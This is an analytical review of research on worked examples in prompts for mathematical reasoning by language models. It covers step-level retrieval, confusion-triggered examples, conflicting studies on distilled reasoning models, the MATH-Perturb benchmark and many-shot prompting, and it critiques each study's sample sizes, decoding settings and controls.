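In *BoostStep*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) look for examples while the model is solving the problem. They asked GPT-4o-mini to compare GPT-4o's wrong solutions with correct ones, and it traced 99.2% of the errors to a particular step rather than to the overall plan. An example that covers only that step could be more useful than a whole similar problem.

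BoostStep takes its examples from PRM800K, a collection of step-by-step solutions to MATH problems, and uses GPT-4o to divide each solution into steps that have a single purpose. For each step of a new solution, the model first writes a draft without help, and a program compares the words of the draft with the steps in the pool. If the closest match has a similarity of at least 0.7, the model receives the problem it came from and the solution up to the matching step, which is marked as the key step. The model then writes its own step again. Otherwise, it gets no example.

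On the units-digit problem, the model might get the pattern of 3s and 7s right and then draft "There are (2009 − 1)/2 = 1004 terms." The count is wrong, but the draft is still about counting terms, so the search could find a step such as "The sequence 5, 8, 11, …, 302 has (302 − 5)/3 + 1 = 100 terms", even from a problem unrelated to units digits. With this step in its context, the model could correct its count to 1,005 and reach the right answer. In a real case from the paper, a draft contained the wrong formula for the tangent of a sum, and the retrieved step supplied the right one.

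The main baselines were zero-shot prompting and four similar problems placed before the target. Scores are in percent:

| Model | Benchmark | Zero-shot | Four similar problems | BoostStep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | MATH500 | 73.4 | 73.8 | 76.4 |
| GPT-4o | average of seven | 66.0 | 67.2 | 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | average of seven | 73.6 | 73.8 | 75.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | AIME 2024 | 43.3 | 38.9 | 47.8 |
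| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2023 | 75.6 | 65.6 | 77.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2024 | 80.0 | 70.0 | 82.2 |

DeepSeek-R1's 2.2-point gain on AIME, which the abstract highlights because the examples came from easier problems, is much too small to show an improvement. Each AIME score is an average of three runs on 30 problems, so R1 gave 74 correct answers out of 90 instead of 72. The difference for 2023 is also two answers. Calling R1 separately for each step may also give it more room to reason than a single zero-shot request does.

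The results for GPT-4o are more convincing, with gains on all seven benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a second attempt at each step without an example. Repeating the same request at temperature 0 should reproduce the draft, so a more useful control would be an irrelevant example. Their closest test used the fourth-best match. On the hardest MATH problems, GPT-4o scored 50.7% zero-shot, 56.0% with the best match and 52.2% with the fourth-best. On AMC 12, a high-school contest, it scored 53.6%, 62.3% and 61.6%, in the same order. The fourth-best match gave almost all of the gain on AMC 12, which suggests that either many steps in the pool are good enough or something other than the match is helping.

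Zhang and colleagues also searched for examples using the previous step or the whole solution so far, instead of a draft. GPT-4o then scored 74.0% and 73.8% respectively on MATH500, little better than zero-shot. Providing examples at each step is therefore not enough to improve accuracy much. The draft seems to matter, probably because it leads to better matches.

In tree search, which uses extra computation, GPT-4o writes several versions of each step and GPT-4o-mini chooses among them. Averaged over MATH500, AMC 10 and AMC 12, the zero-shot score was 60.9%, tree search without examples scored 65.2%, and BoostStep without tree search scored 66.6%. Using step examples to write the candidates raised the tree search score to 68.6%. Extra computation alone can therefore bring a gain almost as large as BoostStep's, but the examples appear to add to that gain.

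### An example when the model hesitates

BoostStep searches for examples at every step, whether or not the model needs help. *Process In-Context Learning* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) waits for a sign of confusion. Its program checks the model's output for words such as "wait" and "maybe", which tend to appear where the model's next-token probabilities are spread over many options. When one appears, the program pauses the model and asks it whether the reasoning so far looks confused. If the model answers yes, it also writes a short summary of the difficulty.

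The search first uses similarity retrieval to narrow the pool to a list of candidates. A separate program then processes each candidate together with the target and the summary, and ranks the candidates by relevance. The top-ranked candidate goes into the model's chain of thought where it paused, and the model continues from there.

On the units-digit problem, the model might write "1004 terms, so every pair cancels. Wait". Its summary might read "unsure whether the count includes the first term", and an example about counting terms could then rank higher. But the first search looks for similar problems without using the summary, so an example from a very different problem might never reach the ranking, although BoostStep could find it.

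The published algorithm also allows only one check in the main experiments, and a trigger word uses it up even if the model reports no confusion. If the model had written "wait" earlier, while verifying that $3^3$ ends in 7, it would have received no help with the count.

Gao and colleagues tested two small reasoning models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions. They sampled at temperature 0.7. AMC23 contains 40 contest problems, and all scores are in percent:

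| Method | Qwen-7B: GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC23 | AIME 2024 | Llama-8B: GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC23 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 90.1 | 88.0 | 82.5 | 50.0 | 75.5 | 66.4 | 82.5 | 46.7 |
| LMS3 | 90.8 | 87.0 | 82.5 | 43.3 | 75.4 | 66.6 | 85.0 | 46.7 |
| Pause, random example | 90.9 | 87.8 | 82.5 | 50.0 | 76.6 | 64.6 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| Similar example, no confusion check | 91.1 | 89.0 | 82.5 | 53.3 | 75.8 | 64.2 | 82.5 | 43.3 |
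| Full method | 91.7 | 90.2 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 76.9 | 70.6 | 90.0 | 53.3 |

The third row is the control that BoostStep lacks, in which the model pauses and describes its confusion as usual but receives a random example. Qwen-7B scored about the same with this control as it did zero-shot, so the pause alone doesn't explain the gain. The full method did use more computation, with 3,951 tokens per problem compared with 3,409 for the baselines.

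The sample size is a bigger weakness than the design. Qwen-7B's 10-point gain on AIME comes from solving 18 problems instead of 15, and its gain on AMC23 is also three problems. The clearest difference is on MATH500, where Llama-8B scores 6 points higher than it does with a random example. That is 30 more problems solved, and almost three times the standard error.

However, Llama-8B's baseline looks too low. The model solved 82.5% of the contest problems in AMC23 but only 75.5% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K and 66.4% of MATH500. The script may have missed many correct answers on the easier sets. If so, an inserted example could raise the score by changing how the output ends.

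One of the paper's cases supports the method better. Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%. The zero-shot solution applied the increase to the full $130,000 and gave a profit of $65,000. With Gao's method, the model stopped at "Wait" and wrote that it was unsure which amount the percentage referred to. The method inserted an example about a home worth 25% more than its purchase price. The model then applied the increase to the $80,000 purchase price and reached the correct profit of $70,000.

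*Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports that reasoning models often ignore inserted text, even when it contains the correct solution. In early runs, the model either stopped reasoning at once or wrote a word like "Wait" and returned to its own approach. The researchers had to rewrite hints in the model's style and block such words for the next 200 tokens. Gao and colleagues insert the example just before the model's "wait", so some of their examples may have had no effect.

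Another option is to let the model decide when to search. Shakya, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs*, gave Llama-3.1-8B a tool for searching mathematical texts and solved problems. Its score on MATH500 rose from 44.2% to 50.6%. Retrieving material only once, before the model started on a problem, instead lowered the score to 42.4%. But the model's own searches helped on 25 problems and hurt on 25, so the gain must have come from problems where it never searched.

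Shakya and colleagues credit the model's awareness of gaps in its knowledge and the chance to pause and reconsider. But the model only pauses when it searches, and the prompts also had different formatting instructions, which could matter because answers were limited to 1,024 tokens. On the hardest level of problems, the model searched 60% of the time and scored 21.6%, slightly below its 23.9% without the search tool.

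## Reasoning models: two studies with opposite results

BoostStep and Process In-Context Learning both gave worked examples to reasoning models, but DeepSeek advises against this for its R1 model. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company reports that few-shot prompting consistently lowers R1's performance. It recommends a prompt that states only the problem and the required output format.

The paper gives no figures for this comparison, but DeepSeek acted on it by removing the examples from three standard knowledge and language tests before scoring R1. Examples also hurt R1 in the BoostStep experiments, where four similar problems in the prompt lowered its AIME scores by 10 points.

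*From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's guide to reasoning models recommended in August 2025 that users avoid chain-of-thought prompts. A model that already reasons before answering has little use for an instruction to think step by step. It could still learn something from a solved problem, so this advice doesn't settle whether examples help.

In 2025, two teams tested whether worked examples help reasoning models, using some of the same models. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, found large gains from examples, while Wang and colleagues found large losses. DeepSeek made the shared models by distillation, fine-tuning smaller Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 outputs generated with R1.

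### Large gains from one example

Ge and colleagues tested five distilled models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights on six mathematics benchmarks. They compared prompts that contained the problem alone, the problem with "Let's think step by step" added, and the problem with five worked examples. The examples were short. Those for GSM8K included the tree-planting problem that Wei and colleagues used in 2022. One example for the harder benchmarks was about a kangaroo that hops a third of the remaining distance each time, and its solution took a single paragraph.

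These are the scores in percent on AIME 2024. The last column gives DeepSeek's own results for the same models without examples.

| Distilled model | Bare problem | "Let's think step by step" | One example | Five examples | DeepSeek's zero-shot score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 3.3 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 28.9 |
| Qwen-7B | 6.7 | 6.7 | 23.3 | 20.0 | 55.5 |
| Llama-8B | 36.7 | 3.3 | – | 23.3 | 50.4 |
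| Qwen-14B | 6.7 | 13.3 | 36.7 | 33.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen-32B | 10.0 | 13.3 | 56.7 | 43.3 | 72.6 |

With one example, Qwen-32B solved 17 of the 30 problems instead of three, a difference much too large to be chance. Ge and colleagues report that the longer prompts raised accuracy in 72% of cases across all the benchmarks and models, including two models from other developers.

They also conclude that one example works better than several, for all datasets and models. This claim is much weaker. They varied the number of examples only on AIME 2024, with four models, and the lead of one example over the next best number was never more than four problems. For Qwen-7B, one example and four examples tied at 23.3%, while two scored 10.0% and three scored 20.0%. Scores that go down and up again like this suggest noise. (Some reasoning models also improve with dozens of examples or more.)

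### A zero-shot score that was far too low

A bigger problem appears in the last column of the table. DeepSeek measured 72.6% accuracy for Qwen-32B with no examples, averaged over 64 attempts at each problem. That is about 22 problems solved, compared with three in Ge's zero-shot test. Even with Ge and colleagues' best prompt, the model scored 16 percentage points lower than in DeepSeek's test.

An independent result supports DeepSeek's figures, though DeepSeek might have chosen settings that suit its own models. Gao and colleagues tested the distilled Qwen-7B on the same AIME problems at temperature 0.7, and it scored 50.0% zero-shot, compared with 6.7% in Ge's test. Ge's scores were also low on easier problems. Qwen-32B solved 42.3% of MATH without examples in Ge's test, while DeepSeek reports 94.3% on MATH500.

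One likely cause is greedy decoding, which Ge and colleagues used throughout. DeepSeek found that it makes reasoning models repeat themselves more often, and that scores then vary a lot between versions of a model saved at different points in training. Once a model has written the same passage a few times, the most probable continuation is often that passage again. Sampling can break the loop by picking a less probable continuation, which greedy decoding never does. DeepSeek's model card recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 to prevent endless repetition. NVIDIA's developer page, *deepseek-ai / deepseek-r1*, lists the same settings and repeats DeepSeek's advice to run several tests.

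Ge's own data contain signs of such loops. The team counted reflections, such as "wait", "hold on" and "let me verify". On AIME 2024 without examples, Qwen-32B averaged 414 reflections per problem and Qwen-1.5B averaged 838. Yet Qwen-32B solved one of these problems in 1,088 tokens, too few for hundreds of reflections, so the average must come from much longer outputs. A model that got stuck and wrote "wait" every 20 tokens until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens would write the word about 1,600 times. One such output in every four would be enough to produce an average of about 410.

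The prompt format could be a second cause. For the Qwen-based models, the prompt was just "Question:", the problem and "Answer:". A model trained for conversation normally receives special markers showing where the user's message ends and its own begins. According to NVIDIA, the later version R1-0528 no longer needs an extra marker at the start of its output to make it reason before answering, which implies that earlier versions sometimes skipped their reasoning without one. Ge's format had no such marker, and many of the zero-shot outputs contained fewer than 30 tokens before the answer.

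Ge and colleagues include a solution that shows what may have happened. In the problem, from AIME 2024, Alice chooses a set $A$ of positive integers, and Bob lists every finite nonempty set of positive integers whose largest element is in $A$. Bob's list has 2,024 sets, and the task is to find the sum of the elements of $A$.

If the largest element is $a$, each of the $a-1$ smaller integers can be in the set or not, which gives $2^{a-1}$ sets. The elements of $A$ therefore correspond to different powers of 2 that add up to 2,024. The only such sum is 1,024 + 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, so the elements of $A$ are 11, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 and 4, which add up to 55. Without examples, Qwen-32B found 55 but then switched several times between that and an "initial answer" of 2024. Nothing in its printed reasoning leads to 2024 as an answer. The model may have written a number straight after "Answer:"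 and only then started to reason. With five examples, it reached 55 in 420 tokens and stopped.

Worked examples could fix both faults. They show that a solution comes after the word "Answer:", which discourages an immediate guess, and they show the solution ending, which discourages a loop. With five examples, correct outputs on MATH clustered around 100 tokens, about the length of a short worked example. Most of this improvement doesn't require any mathematics in the examples. Adding only the sentence "Let's think step by step" raised Qwen-32B's score on MATH from 42.3% to 75.6%, compared with 79.0% for five examples. On GSM8K, the sentence did better than the examples, with 92.0% against 83.2%. AIME is the exception, as the model solved only one more problem with the sentence but ten more with the five examples.

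The Llama-based model's prompt used "User:" and "Assistant:", which is closer to the format of a conversation. The model averaged only 60 reflections per problem. It had by far the highest zero-shot AIME score of the distilled models in Ge's test, although it came fourth of the five in DeepSeek's. Five examples lowered its accuracy on four of the six benchmarks, including GSM8K, where it fell from 78.2% to 69.1%, and AIME, where it fell from 36.7% to 23.3%. They raised it slightly on MATH, from 64.3% to 66.7%, and much more on multiple-choice questions from the SAT, a US college entrance test, from 65.6% to 87.5%. The prompt format may not explain why this model responded differently to examples, because its original weights also differed from those of the others.

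Ge and colleagues explain the reflections differently. They think training has made the models oversensitive to words like "wait", and that examples correct this. As evidence, they show that the distilled Llama-8B attends more to "Wait" and "double-check" in a test sentence than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct does. But Llama-8B had the fewest reflections on AIME, and examples didn't help it there. Explaining the hundreds of reflections in the Qwen-based models would require evidence from those models.

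Cheng and colleagues found a scoring fault that made zero-shot prompting look worse than it was on GSM8K. The decoding and prompt format probably did the same in Ge's comparison. Repeating that comparison with DeepSeek's recommended temperature and the proper conversation markers would show how much of the gain from worked examples remains.

### Large losses from similar problems

Wang and colleagues used settings closer to those DeepSeek recommends. They sampled at temperature 0.5 and top-p 0.95 and averaged five runs. On AIME 2025, their main mathematics test, the distilled Qwen-7B scored 42.0% without examples, so their baseline doesn't have the same fault as Ge's.

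The examples were also very different. They came from OpenThoughts-114k, a set of about 114,000 problems in mathematics, science, programming and puzzles, with long solutions written by R1. For each target problem, the team retrieved the most similar examples and included R1's full reasoning. They expected this to be a favourable test, because the examples were relevant and the solutions came from a stronger model.

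| | Ge and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | greedy, one run | temperature 0.5, five runs |
| Competition problems | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
| Examples | up to five, a paragraph each | up to three, about 6,100 tokens of reasoning each |
| Qwen-7B without examples | 6.7% | 42.0% |
| Effect of one example | gains of 10 to 47 points | losses of about 6 to 16 points |

Wang and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models and the distilled Qwen-7B and Qwen-32B, and all five did worse with examples. With three examples, accuracy on AIME fell by up to 35 points. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points with one example and by 4 to 8 with three.

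Some of the smaller losses could be chance. On the assumptions of Miller's illustration, randomness between runs gives the difference between two five-run averages a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{30}\times\frac{1}{6\times 5}} \approx 0.047,$$

or almost 5 points. A loss of 6 points for a single model is therefore weak evidence, while losses of 16 or 35 points are well outside the noise. The consistency across models and benchmarks also makes chance an unlikely explanation for the overall pattern.

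Wang and colleagues think their result conflicts with the theory that examples act as implicit fine-tuning, which Dai and colleagues proposed and LMS3 builds on. The distilled models had been trained on R1's solutions. If reading an example were like another step of that training, more solutions of the same kind should at least do no harm. The result may not rule out the theory, since a training step on one unsuitable problem can also make a model worse at another. But the theory doesn't explain as well why examples that help in training hurt in a prompt.

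The length of the examples is a simpler explanation that the experiment doesn't rule out. On AIME, R1's reasoning averaged 6,142 tokens per example and its final solution another 751, so three examples took up about 20,700 tokens. The context limit was about 32,000 tokens, and such a limit normally covers both the prompt and the output, so about 11,000 tokens were left for the model's output. In other tests, the small Qwen3-1.7B used about 18,000 tokens per competition problem. Many outputs may have run out of space before reaching an answer, which would help to explain why three examples hurt performance so much more than one.

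A single example of average length leaves about 25,000 tokens, so lack of space is less likely to explain the losses with one example, though the example's length could still distract the model. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues could have reported how many outputs reached the limit and tested an unrelated R1 solution of the same length. If unrelated solutions gave the same results, similarity would not be the cause.

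### Digits that match and chairs that don't

Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to two kinds of mistake. In the first, the model treats the target problem as if it were the example and copies steps from the example. In the second, the example contains a useful method, but the model fails to identify it or apply it correctly.

Their main case of copying involves a target problem about eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The retrieved example also uses the digits 1 to 8, but asks for two four-digit numbers with the smallest possible difference. Its solution splits the digits into two groups with sums of around 18. The model's solution carried this over, requiring the digits in the odd positions and those in the even positions to each add up to 18. Wang and colleagues say this ignores the target's requirements of an even last digit and an alternating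 digit sum divisible by 11.

But the sums of 18 are correct. Let $O$ be the sum of the digits in odd positions and $E$ the sum in even positions. The digits 1 to 8 add up to 36, so $O+E=36$. For the number to be divisible by 11, $O-E$ must be a multiple of 11. It must also be even, because $O+E$ is even, so it can only be 0 or ±22. A difference of 22 would need four of the digits to add up to 7, but the smallest possible sum is $1+2+3+4=10$. So $O-E=0$, and both sums are 18.

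The rest of the solution is counting. There are eight ways to choose four of the digits so that they sum to 18. Each allows $4!\times 4!=576$ arrangements, so 4,608 numbers are divisible by 11. Exactly half of them end in an even digit, so 2,304 are divisible by 22. A model that left out the condition that the last digit be even would get 4,608.

The model may well have copied the number 18 without working out why it applied. But the copied step would have led toward the correct answer, so any error in the final answer must have come from elsewhere. The case is therefore poor evidence that copying lowers accuracy.

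The example's method is also odd for its own problem. If each digit appears once, the closest two numbers are 5123 and 4876, which differ by 247. Their digits add up to 11 and 25, so balancing the sums doesn't lead to this answer.

The case about chairs is more convincing. In the target problem, eight people sit in a row of 16 chairs so that nobody has a neighbour on both sides. The example instead forbids certain pairs of neighbours, and it lists them explicitly as A–B, B–C and so on. Listing the forbidden patterns is also useful for the target, where they are three occupied chairs in a row, such as 1–2–3 or 2–3–4.

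The model instead assumed a much stricter rule, that no two people could sit next to each other. This rules out seating people in chairs 1, 2 and 4, which the original rule allows as long as chair 3 stays empty. The eight empty chairs leave nine gaps where people can sit, counting both ends. There are 2,907 ways to choose the occupied chairs if each gap can hold up to two people, but only 9 if each gap can hold just one.

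The example may have caused this mistake. Wang and colleagues classify it as failed transfer rather than copying, but it could be either. "No two adjacent" is very close to the example's rule about pairs, though a model could also misread the target problem this way without any example. Comparing how often the same mistake occurred with and without examples would be much better evidence than individual cases.

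The team did run one test that helps to locate the problem. A reasoning model first writes its reasoning $z$ and then its final answer $y$. With examples $\mathcal{D}$ in the prompt, both stages can depend on them:

$$p(y,z\mid x,\mathcal{D}) = p(z\mid x,\mathcal{D})\;p(y\mid x,z,\mathcal{D}).$$

The first factor is the probability of the reasoning, and the second is the probability of the answer given that reasoning. Wang and colleagues let two models reason with one example in the prompt, then removed the example before the models wrote their answers. Accuracy was higher than with the ordinary one-example prompt but still lower than zero-shot. Since removing the example recovered only some of the lost accuracy, the example seems to lower accuracy at least partly by affecting the reasoning.

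### Turning an example into advice

Wang and colleagues then designed a method called Insight-to-Solve (I2S), which uses the example without showing its solution to the model at the moment it solves the target. It has three steps. For the problem about chairs, they might go like this, with invented wording:

1. **Compare.** The model reads both problems, but neither solution, and describes how they are alike and different. It might write that both restrict who can sit together, but the example forbids pairs while the target only forbids having neighbours on both sides.
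2. **Extract.** The model reads the example's solution along with the comparison and writes down ideas that could carry over. It might write: "Turn the rule into a list of forbidden patterns." Its instructions tell it not to solve the target yet.
3. **Solve.** The model receives the target, the comparison and the ideas, but not the example's solution. It could now list the patterns 1–2–3, 2–3–4 and so on, and count the choices that avoid them.

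The comparison should discourage copying, and the second step should help with transfer. In a longer version, I2S+, the model then revises its reasoning up to three times. In each round it lists possible errors and ways to check for them, evaluates these suggestions and uses the best one for the revision.

Each solution costs more computation than a zero-shot attempt, so Wang and colleagues compared their method with a majority vote over several zero-shot solutions. They matched I2S with a vote over three solutions, because I2S makes three calls that include the target problem. They matched I2S+ with a vote over 32. These are the scores in percent on AIME 2025:

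| Model | Zero-shot | I2S | Vote over 3 | I2S+ | Vote over 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen-7B | 42.0 | 48.0 | 46.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Distilled Qwen-14B | 50.0 | 54.0 | 51.3 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0 | 41.3 | 39.3 | 42.7 | 44.7 |

I2S beat zero-shot prompting for all three models, while an ordinary prompt with examples had done worse than zero-shot. This suggests that how an example is presented to a model matters a great deal. But I2S beat the vote over three solutions by only 1.3 to 2.7 points, less than one AIME problem is worth, and the vote over 32 solutions beat I2S+ by 0.7 to 2.0 points. On GPQA, I2S+ did better than the vote over 32 for two of the three models.

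The scores for I2S+ are also slightly too high. The paper lists the accuracy after each round of revision, but its main results use each model's best round. On AIME, the best round was the third for Qwen-14B and the first for Qwen3-1.7B. The score for Qwen3-1.7B fell from 42.7% to 40.7% in the second round. Someone using the method on new problems wouldn't know when to stop. The introduction also gives the I2S+ gain for Qwen-7B on AIME as 12.0 points, but the table of results shows 9.3.

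I2S also did not beat every alternative that uses extra computation. With Qwen-14B, I2S scored 54.0%, while having the model criticise and rewrite its own solution scored 56.7% and showing it its previous answers scored 58.0%. Neither of these alternatives uses worked examples.

The paper doesn't test I2S without a relevant example. The researchers could ask the model to list useful strategies for the target before solving it, or put a random problem through the same three steps. Without such a test, we can't tell whether the gain comes from the example or from planning before solving. This matters especially for GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model. Because it doesn't reason at length by default, it has more to gain from any procedure that makes it write more. Its score on AIME rose from 34.0% to 48.0% with I2S, the largest gain in the paper, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gained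 only 2.7 points.

### An example that almost matches

If similarity misleads reasoning models, the effect should be strongest when the example looks almost identical to the target but needs a different method. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) built such a test in *MATH-Perturb*. Twelve doctoral students wrote two altered versions of each of 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, changing as few words as possible. The original method still solves the simple version but fails on the hard one.

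One original problem is to find the probability that three people, chosen at random from ten around a table, sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 groups of three consecutive seats, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three people speak in a particular order, and the second speaker must sit next to both the first and the third. Order now matters, so there are $10\times 9\times 8=720$ choices. The second speaker can be any of the ten people, and the other two can take the neighbouring seats in two ways, so the answer is 20/720, or 1/36.

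Similarity retrieval would almost always choose the original as the example, because the embeddings reflect the shared wording but not the change of method. When Huang and colleagues used the embedding of a hard version to search the 279 original problems, the matching original nearly always came first.

The team tested 18 models on the altered problems, first zero-shot and then with the original problem and its solution as an example. For some models they also tried a random example from the same subject. These are selected results for the hard versions. "Gained" counts the problems that a model solved only with the original as an example, and "Lost" counts those it solved only without it.

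| Model | Zero-shot (%) | With original (%) | Gained | Lost | With random example (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 78.5 | 78.5 | 24 | 24 | 76.0 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 72.4 | 74.2 | 26 | 21 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 78.1 | 79.2 | 20 | 17 | – |
| GPT-4o | 39.4 | 43.0 | 41 | 31 | 37.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38.7 | 49.5 | 57 | 27 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0 | 10.8 | 20 | 18 | 6.5 |

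Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved a net 30 more problems, a gain of more than three times the standard error. A random example raised its score by only about 2 points, so the content of the original must have helped, even though its method no longer worked. A solution to a related problem can still supply a formula or a way to set up the calculation. None of the three reasoning models' scores changed by more than chance would explain.

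Huang and colleagues interpret o1-mini's result as two opposite effects that cancel out. On their account, the example taught the model something useful on 24 problems and misled it on another 24. This may be partly true, but chance could account for many of the changes, as with the 183 changed answers in Cheng's experiment. The team gave o1-mini one hard problem 20 times without an example, and it succeeded 15 times. On a problem like that, two identical attempts give different results

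$$2 \times 0.75 \times 0.25 = 37.5\%$$

of the time. In the experiment, o1-mini's result changed on 48 of the 279 problems, or 17%. A second zero-shot run would show how many of those changes had anything to do with the example.

The original version of the repeated problem asks for all integers $n$ that satisfy an equation, while the hard version alters the equation and asks only for the smallest. In all five of its failures, o1-mini listed every solution it had found, as the original would require. The prompt contained no example, so the original wording could only have come from training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes answered 1/12 to the altered table problem, apparently for the same reason. From 20 errors, Huang and colleagues estimate that this kind of memorisation caused 40% of o1-mini's failures on the hard versions. Mistakes that look like copying from an example can therefore occur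 when the prompt has none, which is another reason to be careful with the cases about digits and chairs.

On the simple versions, where the original method still works, the example raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 58.4% to 83.2%, while o1-mini scored 95.0% with or without it. The other two reasoning models each gained a net ten problems, about 3.6 points. Reasoning models can use an example that contains the right method, but they already solve most of these problems without one.

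These results make similarity a less likely explanation for the losses that Wang and colleagues found. The original problems in *MATH-Perturb* are at least as close to their targets as any problem retrieved from OpenThoughts would be, and their solutions use a method that no longer works on the targets. Even so, they didn't lower the overall accuracy of any of the three reasoning models. Length is one important difference between the studies, since a MATH solution is usually a paragraph or two, while R1's reasoning runs to thousands of tokens. But the models also differ, and Huang and colleagues didn't test any of the distilled ones. Testing the distilled Qwen-7B on the same retrieved problems, once with short solutions and once with R1's full reasoning, would help show whether length explains the different results.

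Results from 2026 add only indirect evidence. *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for the languages of Southeast Asia, reports that several models did notably worse on mathematics and science with three examples than with none. The examples gave only final answers, which the paper suggests led the models to skip their own reasoning. This explanation is plausible, but the result is only weak evidence about examples with full solutions.

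*Absurd World* (2026) tested reasoning about situations in which the ordinary rules of the world have changed. R1-0528 solved every problem without examples and between 88% and 98% with them, depending on which rules had changed. This fits DeepSeek's warning about the original R1, although a model that scores 100% without examples cannot improve with them. Examples also hurt Gemma-2-27B, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, which scored 7% with them under one set of rules.

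## Dozens or hundreds of examples: how number and order matter

The three examples in Wang and colleagues' longest prompts took up about 20,700 tokens because they contained R1's full reasoning. Textbook solutions are much shorter, and newer models accept far longer prompts. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, accepts up to 2 million tokens, about a thousand times GPT-3's limit. Researchers can therefore give a model hundreds of solved problems instead of choosing eight.

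### From eight examples to hundreds

In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), Agarwal, Singh and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro up to hundreds of solved MATH problems. It did better than with a few, both on other MATH problems and on GSM8K. They also tried two prompts that need no human-written solutions. In reinforced in-context learning, the model writes solutions to the example problems, and the experimenter keeps those that reach the correct answer. These generally worked better than the human-written ones. The other prompt, which contained only problems, could also work well on hard reasoning tasks. That is hard to explain if examples help by teaching methods, since unsolved problems don't show any.

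Later models didn't show the same gain. In *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*, Honda, Murakami and Zhang (2025) took 400 examples from MATH500 and tested models on the remaining 100 problems and on 500 problems from GSM8K. A later version of Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 86.3% on the MATH problems with eight examples and 82.3% with 400. On GSM8K, its score went from 94.5% to 95.1%. The differences are four problems on MATH and three on GSM8K, too few to be clear evidence of harm or benefit. GPT-4.1 didn't improve on either benchmark, and it made more formatting errors with the longer prompts. Honda and colleagues suggest that strong models have already learned this kind of mathematics, so a few examples are enough.

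When many examples help, a few of them may be responsible. In *From Few to Many*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each example contributed to Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on three BIG-Bench Hard tasks. On a task about recognising shapes from drawing code, the 10 best examples worked at least as well as the 30 worst. On a task about ambiguous pronouns, fewer than 20 good examples worked nearly as well as all 42. A larger random set may help partly because it is more likely to include the good examples.

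### More examples for reasoning models

Most research on very long prompts has used classification tasks, where each example is a sentence and a label. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models on mathematics with up to 128 worked examples. They used problems and textbook solutions from the MATH training set, one subject at a time, and compared four instruction-tuned models with four reasoning models. Every prompt asked for a boxed answer and ended with "Let's think step by step."

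Chung and colleagues found that the reasoning model Qwen3-14B scored 66.18% on geometry with 16 examples and 73.07% with 128. The whole gain came between 64 and 128 examples, as the model scored 65.76% with 32 and 65.14% with 64. The paper doesn't state the size of the test, but the percentages fit the 479 geometry problems in MATH's test set. If the test used those problems, the model solved 33 more with 128 examples than with 16, a gain of about three standard errors. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 also improved with more examples, while the instruction-tuned models were unstable and often got worse.

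It is hard to judge the size of that instability, because the charts for three of the instruction-tuned models show each score as a number of standard deviations from the model's own average. On such a scale, a swing of half a point can look as large as a swing of ten. A repeat of the experiment with newly sampled examples gives ordinary percentages. These are averages over five random orders of the examples, with the standard deviation between orders:

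| Model and subject | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 128 (geometry: 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 86.3 ± 0.9 | 88.1 ± 0.3 | 88.9 ± 0.8 | 91.2 ± 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | 83.5 ± 0.8 | 85.2 ± 0.5 | 88.0 ± 0.8 | 86.9 ± 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | 58.4 ± 0.8 | 59.0 ± 0.9 | 57.7 ± 1.1 | 57.4 ± 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, geometry | 23.6 ± 3.6 | 22.2 ± 8.1 | 26.0 ± 6.4 | 32.8 ± 6.3 |

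The two Qwen3 models improved, which is better evidence than the single jump on geometry. Qwen2.5-14B hardly changed. Llama-3.1-8B, an instruction-tuned model, gained 9 points, which doesn't fit the claim that only reasoning models benefit. Neither does the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a reasoning model that scored between 74.7% and 76.0% on geometry with 16, 32, 64 and 128 examples in their original order.

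Chung and colleagues argue that a model needs its reasoning mode to make use of so many examples. Qwen3-14B's geometry score with 128 examples fell from 73.07% to 65.76% when this mode was turned off. But turning it off would probably lower the score without examples too, so the drop doesn't show that the mode helps the model use them.

A bigger problem is that the paper's tables start at 16 examples and give no zero-shot score, so they don't show whether 128 examples are better than none. If Qwen3-14B could solve 74% of the geometry problems zero-shot, for example, 16 textbook examples would have lowered its score by about 8 points, and 128 would have recovered only most of that loss. This concern is realistic because Cheng and colleagues found that up to eight examples rarely beat the zero-shot prompt on Qwen2.5 models.

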